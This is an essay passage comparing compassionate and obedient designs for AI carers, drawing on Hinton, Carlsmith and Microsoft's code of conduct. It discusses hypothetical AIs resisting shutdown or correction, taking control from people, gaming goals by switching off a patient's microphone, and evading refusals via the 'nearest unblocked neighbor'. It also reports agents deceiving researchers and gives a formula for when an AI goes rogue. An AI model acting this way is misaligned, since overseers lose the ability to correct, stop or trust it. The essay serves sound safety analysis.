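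In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li, Perry and colleagues (2025) found that people clearly preferred empathy they believed came from a person. In nine studies, 6,282 participants described emotional situations of their own and received a sympathetic reply. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that theirs came from a person. Those participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. Their ratings fell if they suspected that the person had used an AI to help.

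These results are compatible because Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared different texts, while Rubin and colleagues compared different labels on texts from the same kind of source. If an AI's better wording raises a rating by one point and the AI label lowers it by half a point, readers will still rate the AI's reply higher. Readers in the first set of experiments were also judging replies to strangers, while those in the second had described their own troubles, and someone in trouble may care more about whether anyone is really listening.

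The label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling and care. We would expect this if people treat such replies as reports of what the writer feels. "I understand why you are upset" may be accurate and useful whoever writes it, but "my heart aches for you" is true only if the writer feels that way. When participants could choose, those who wanted emotional engagement consistently chose a person.

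We can't tell from either result whether an AI has compassion. High ratings show that it writes well, but a machine that wanted approval would also write well. The effect of the label shows that people value believing that someone feels for them, and a lie about the author was enough to produce that belief. A developer who cared only about ratings would have a reason to hide that the carer was a machine. Most people would think this deception wronged the woman even if she never found out, which suggests that they want the feeling to be real as well as to believe in it.

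### Hinton's caring parent

The argument from reliability doesn't require deciding what machines feel. As an agent becomes more powerful, more depends on what it does in new situations, and therefore on its motive. Geoffrey Hinton has become the best-known advocate of giving AI a caring motive for this reason.

In 2025 Hinton spoke of building "maternal instincts" into AI, arguing that a mother and her baby are the only example of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li thought this was the wrong way to frame the problem and called instead for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Hinton returned to the idea on 20 October 2026 at Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife. According to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, he compared a highly capable AI to a parent looking after a dependent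 child. At the festival he told *The Telegraph* that developers should make AIs "so they really care about us", adding, "if we don't do that, we're toast."

Hinton focuses on motives because he thinks understanding won't be enough. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports an example he gave in September of an AI told to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI might decide to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world. But Hinton thinks today's AIs mainly pursue whatever goal they have been given, not our well-being. He pointed to a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by AI agents instructed to exploit a software flaw. The agents worked out how to collaborate and deceived the researchers about what they were doing.

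Hinton has serious doubts about his own proposal. At Starmus he questioned whether a protective disposition would last in a system that could rewrite its own code. The standard reply, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out in 2008, is that an agent that wants something has a reason to go on wanting it. If someone offered a mother a pill that would end her love for her child, she would refuse, because she could foresee that the child would suffer. An AI that really cared about people would likewise refuse to delete its concern for them.

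The reply holds for a deliberate change that the AI understands, but it is weaker for a series of small changes that each look like an improvement, or for an error in designing a successor. It also applies to any motive, including one that is close to genuine care but not the same. A machine that wanted quiet, for example, would protect that motive just as firmly, and would have a reason to resist developers who discovered the mistake and tried to correct it.

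Hinton also doubts that a caring AI would always leave people in control. He expects a very benevolent superintelligence to push people aside only when its task required it. But if it were much smarter than us, he said in September, "a lot of the time it just will take control away from us", because that is how to get things done. The comparison with a parent rather supports him. Good parents decide when a small child goes to bed and what medicine she takes, and they don't let her overrule them. Adults might object to being treated this way even if they were well cared for.

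### Dependable refusal

Joe Carlsmith agrees about the danger but concludes that developers shouldn't aim for an AI they could trust to run the world. He thinks even an AI with exactly the right long-term goals would probably take over if it easily could, because control would help it achieve them. He wants developers to build AIs that follow instructions and dependably refuse to go rogue, which includes resisting shutdown, resisting changes to their values or seizing power.

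He describes an AI's temptation to go rogue in terms of four quantities. Satisfaction is how content it is with the best option that isn't rogue. Ambition is how much it wants the power it could gain. Failure aversion is how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt, and inhibition is its aversion to the steps that an attempt would involve. A simple formula, with invented numbers, shows how these might interact:

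value of going rogue = p × ambition − (1 − p) × failure aversion − inhibition.

Here p is the chance of success, and the AI behaves as long as the result is lower than its satisfaction. Suppose a compassionate AI works for a hospital and could relieve far more suffering if it controlled the whole health service. Let its ambition be 100, its failure aversion 20 and its satisfaction 10. If an attempt has a 30% chance of success, the first two terms come to 30 − 14 = 16, so any inhibition above 6 stops it. If the AI becomes more capable and the chance rises to 90%, the terms come to 90 − 2 = 88, and stopping it takes an inhibition above 78.

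In this example compassion makes the AI more dangerous, because the more suffering it could relieve with power, the more ambitious it is. An AI that cared only about keeping tidy records might have less to gain from power. Carlsmith would keep p low by limiting the AI's options and making its inhibition strong. But he thinks an absolute prohibition would be a mistake, since an AI that would do anything to avoid the slightest risk of breaking a rule wouldn't be much use.

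The inhibition he has in mind applies to actions, not to their results. An AI with this kind of inhibition against lying checks whether what it is about to say is a lie and, if so, doesn't say it, even if that will lead it to tell five lies later. An AI whose goal was to minimise the number of lies in the world could justify telling one now, or could seize power to stop other people from lying.

### Why a near miss might be good enough

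Carlsmith thinks inhibitions of this kind can survive small errors better than goals can. He imagines one AI that avoids dishonesty and another that avoids breaches of "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that agrees with honesty throughout training. The second AI might still refuse to deceive people in every dangerous situation it actually meets. Similarly, two people can disagree about whether some bizarre hypothetical counts as lying and both be trustworthy in ordinary life.

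Carlsmith compares this with recognising cats. An image classifier may still recognise cats in new photographs even if it works quite differently from human vision and can be fooled by specially designed pictures. Asking for the most catlike image possible is a harder test, because the search will find whatever quirks the classifier has. He suggests that refusing bad options is more like recognising cats in photographs, while pursuing a goal as far as possible is more like searching for the most catlike image.

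If the care machine's goal only approximates compassion, such as ending the signs of pain, it looks for the easiest way to achieve that goal and switches off the microphone. Suppose instead that its goal is to finish its rounds, but it refuses any action that it classifies as abandoning a patient in pain. A slightly wrong idea of abandonment might lead it to misjudge a borderline case, such as a patient who says she wants to be alone, but it has no reason to look for such cases.

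However, the AI does have a reason to look for ways around its refusal to abandon patients. If neglecting them would let it finish sooner, it may find a kind of neglect that its idea of abandonment doesn't cover. Carlsmith calls this the problem of the "nearest unblocked neighbor" and regards it as one of the two biggest obstacles to his approach, along with giving the inhibition the right weight. He also worries that intelligent minds may generally tend to pursue their own ends, so that an obedient superintelligence would always be unnatural. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on strangely motivated AIs that are smarter than people to turn down power. If developers have to do this, he wants them to move quickly to something better.

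The dependable refusal in Carlsmith's argument is itself a motive, because it determines what the AI would do if it had the chance to take control. A machine that refused only because it expected a reviewer to check would lack that motive. His argument therefore doesn't show that motives are irrelevant as long as behaviour is safe, although it is sometimes taken to. Carlsmith disagrees with Hinton about which motive developers need, and the one he proposes is narrower and probably easier to produce.

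Carlsmith is concerned with catastrophes, and no catastrophe follows if the care machine ignores a woman who lies awake in pain and says nothing. The machine could accept every shutdown and never seek power, and still leave her in pain all night. It will help her only if someone has given it an instruction that covers her case or if it wants her pain to end.

### Microsoft puts control first

Microsoft has chosen something close to Carlsmith's approach. On 14 September 2026 it published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which covers the models the company develops itself. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports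 that the code's one overriding objective is for people to keep meaningful control over AI. Microsoft wasn't yet using the code to train models. It planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year, after a public consultation, and use it from 2027.

*Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) summarises the code's main rules. People matter more than AI, which must always be subordinate to them. Models may not resist correction or shutdown by authorised people, hide what they are doing, or extend their goals beyond what an operator asked for. Any AI that a model delegates work to must accept the same limits. Users and operators can't override certain red lines, including a ban on helping with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction.

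Hinton and Microsoft therefore have nearly opposite relationships between people and AI in mind. Hinton imagines the AI as a parent, which has more power than the people it protects and keeps them safe because it loves them. In Microsoft's view the AI is a subordinate, and people are safe because they can stop it.

Compassion and Microsoft's rules would conflict in the care machine if a nurse ordered it to shut down for the night while the woman was in pain. A machine that wanted her pain to end would have a reason to refuse, or at least to stall. Microsoft's rules would require it to shut down, though it could first tell the nurse about the pain. The woman might then have a bad night. But if the machine refused, the nurse couldn't easily tell whether it was acting for the patient or for some other reason, since a machine with another motive would give the same explanation. As long as nobody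 can verify a machine's motives, there is a good case for having it accept shutdown, even when its stated reason for refusing is kind.

The ban on extending goals has a less obvious drawback. If the operator asks the machine to respond whenever the woman cries, and it keeps strictly to that request, it won't look for signs that she is in pain when she is quiet. The operator can ask it to relieve her pain instead, but then the machine has to judge what that includes. The more strictly developers forbid it to use its own judgement, the more they depend on someone having foreseen that she might be in pain without crying.

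The rules also need a motive to support them, since a model may accept shutdown only when it couldn't safely refuse. But a failure of obedience is often easier to recognise than a failure of compassion, because anyone can see whether a machine has switched off when told to, whereas a patient's pain may leave no sign.

### If machines feel nothing

Many people are convinced that machines have no experiences. On their view, none of the three care machines has compassion in the full sense, so the argument from feeling can't help them choose between the machines. The argument does support telling the woman that her carer is a machine and making sure that people visit her too.

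If Véliz is right, no machine can earn moral credit, and praise or blame belongs to the people who made and used it. If acting for a reason requires only the right kind of internal state, the machine that responds to the woman's pain might earn a little credit without feeling anything, though it is hard to see what anyone would do differently as a result.

The argument from reliability still holds if the machine feels nothing, because a machine can act on a motive without feeling it. A daughter choosing between two machines to care for her mother might be certain that neither feels anything. If one would turn off the microphone when it got the chance and the other would go to her mother's bed, she would still have good reason to pay more for the second.
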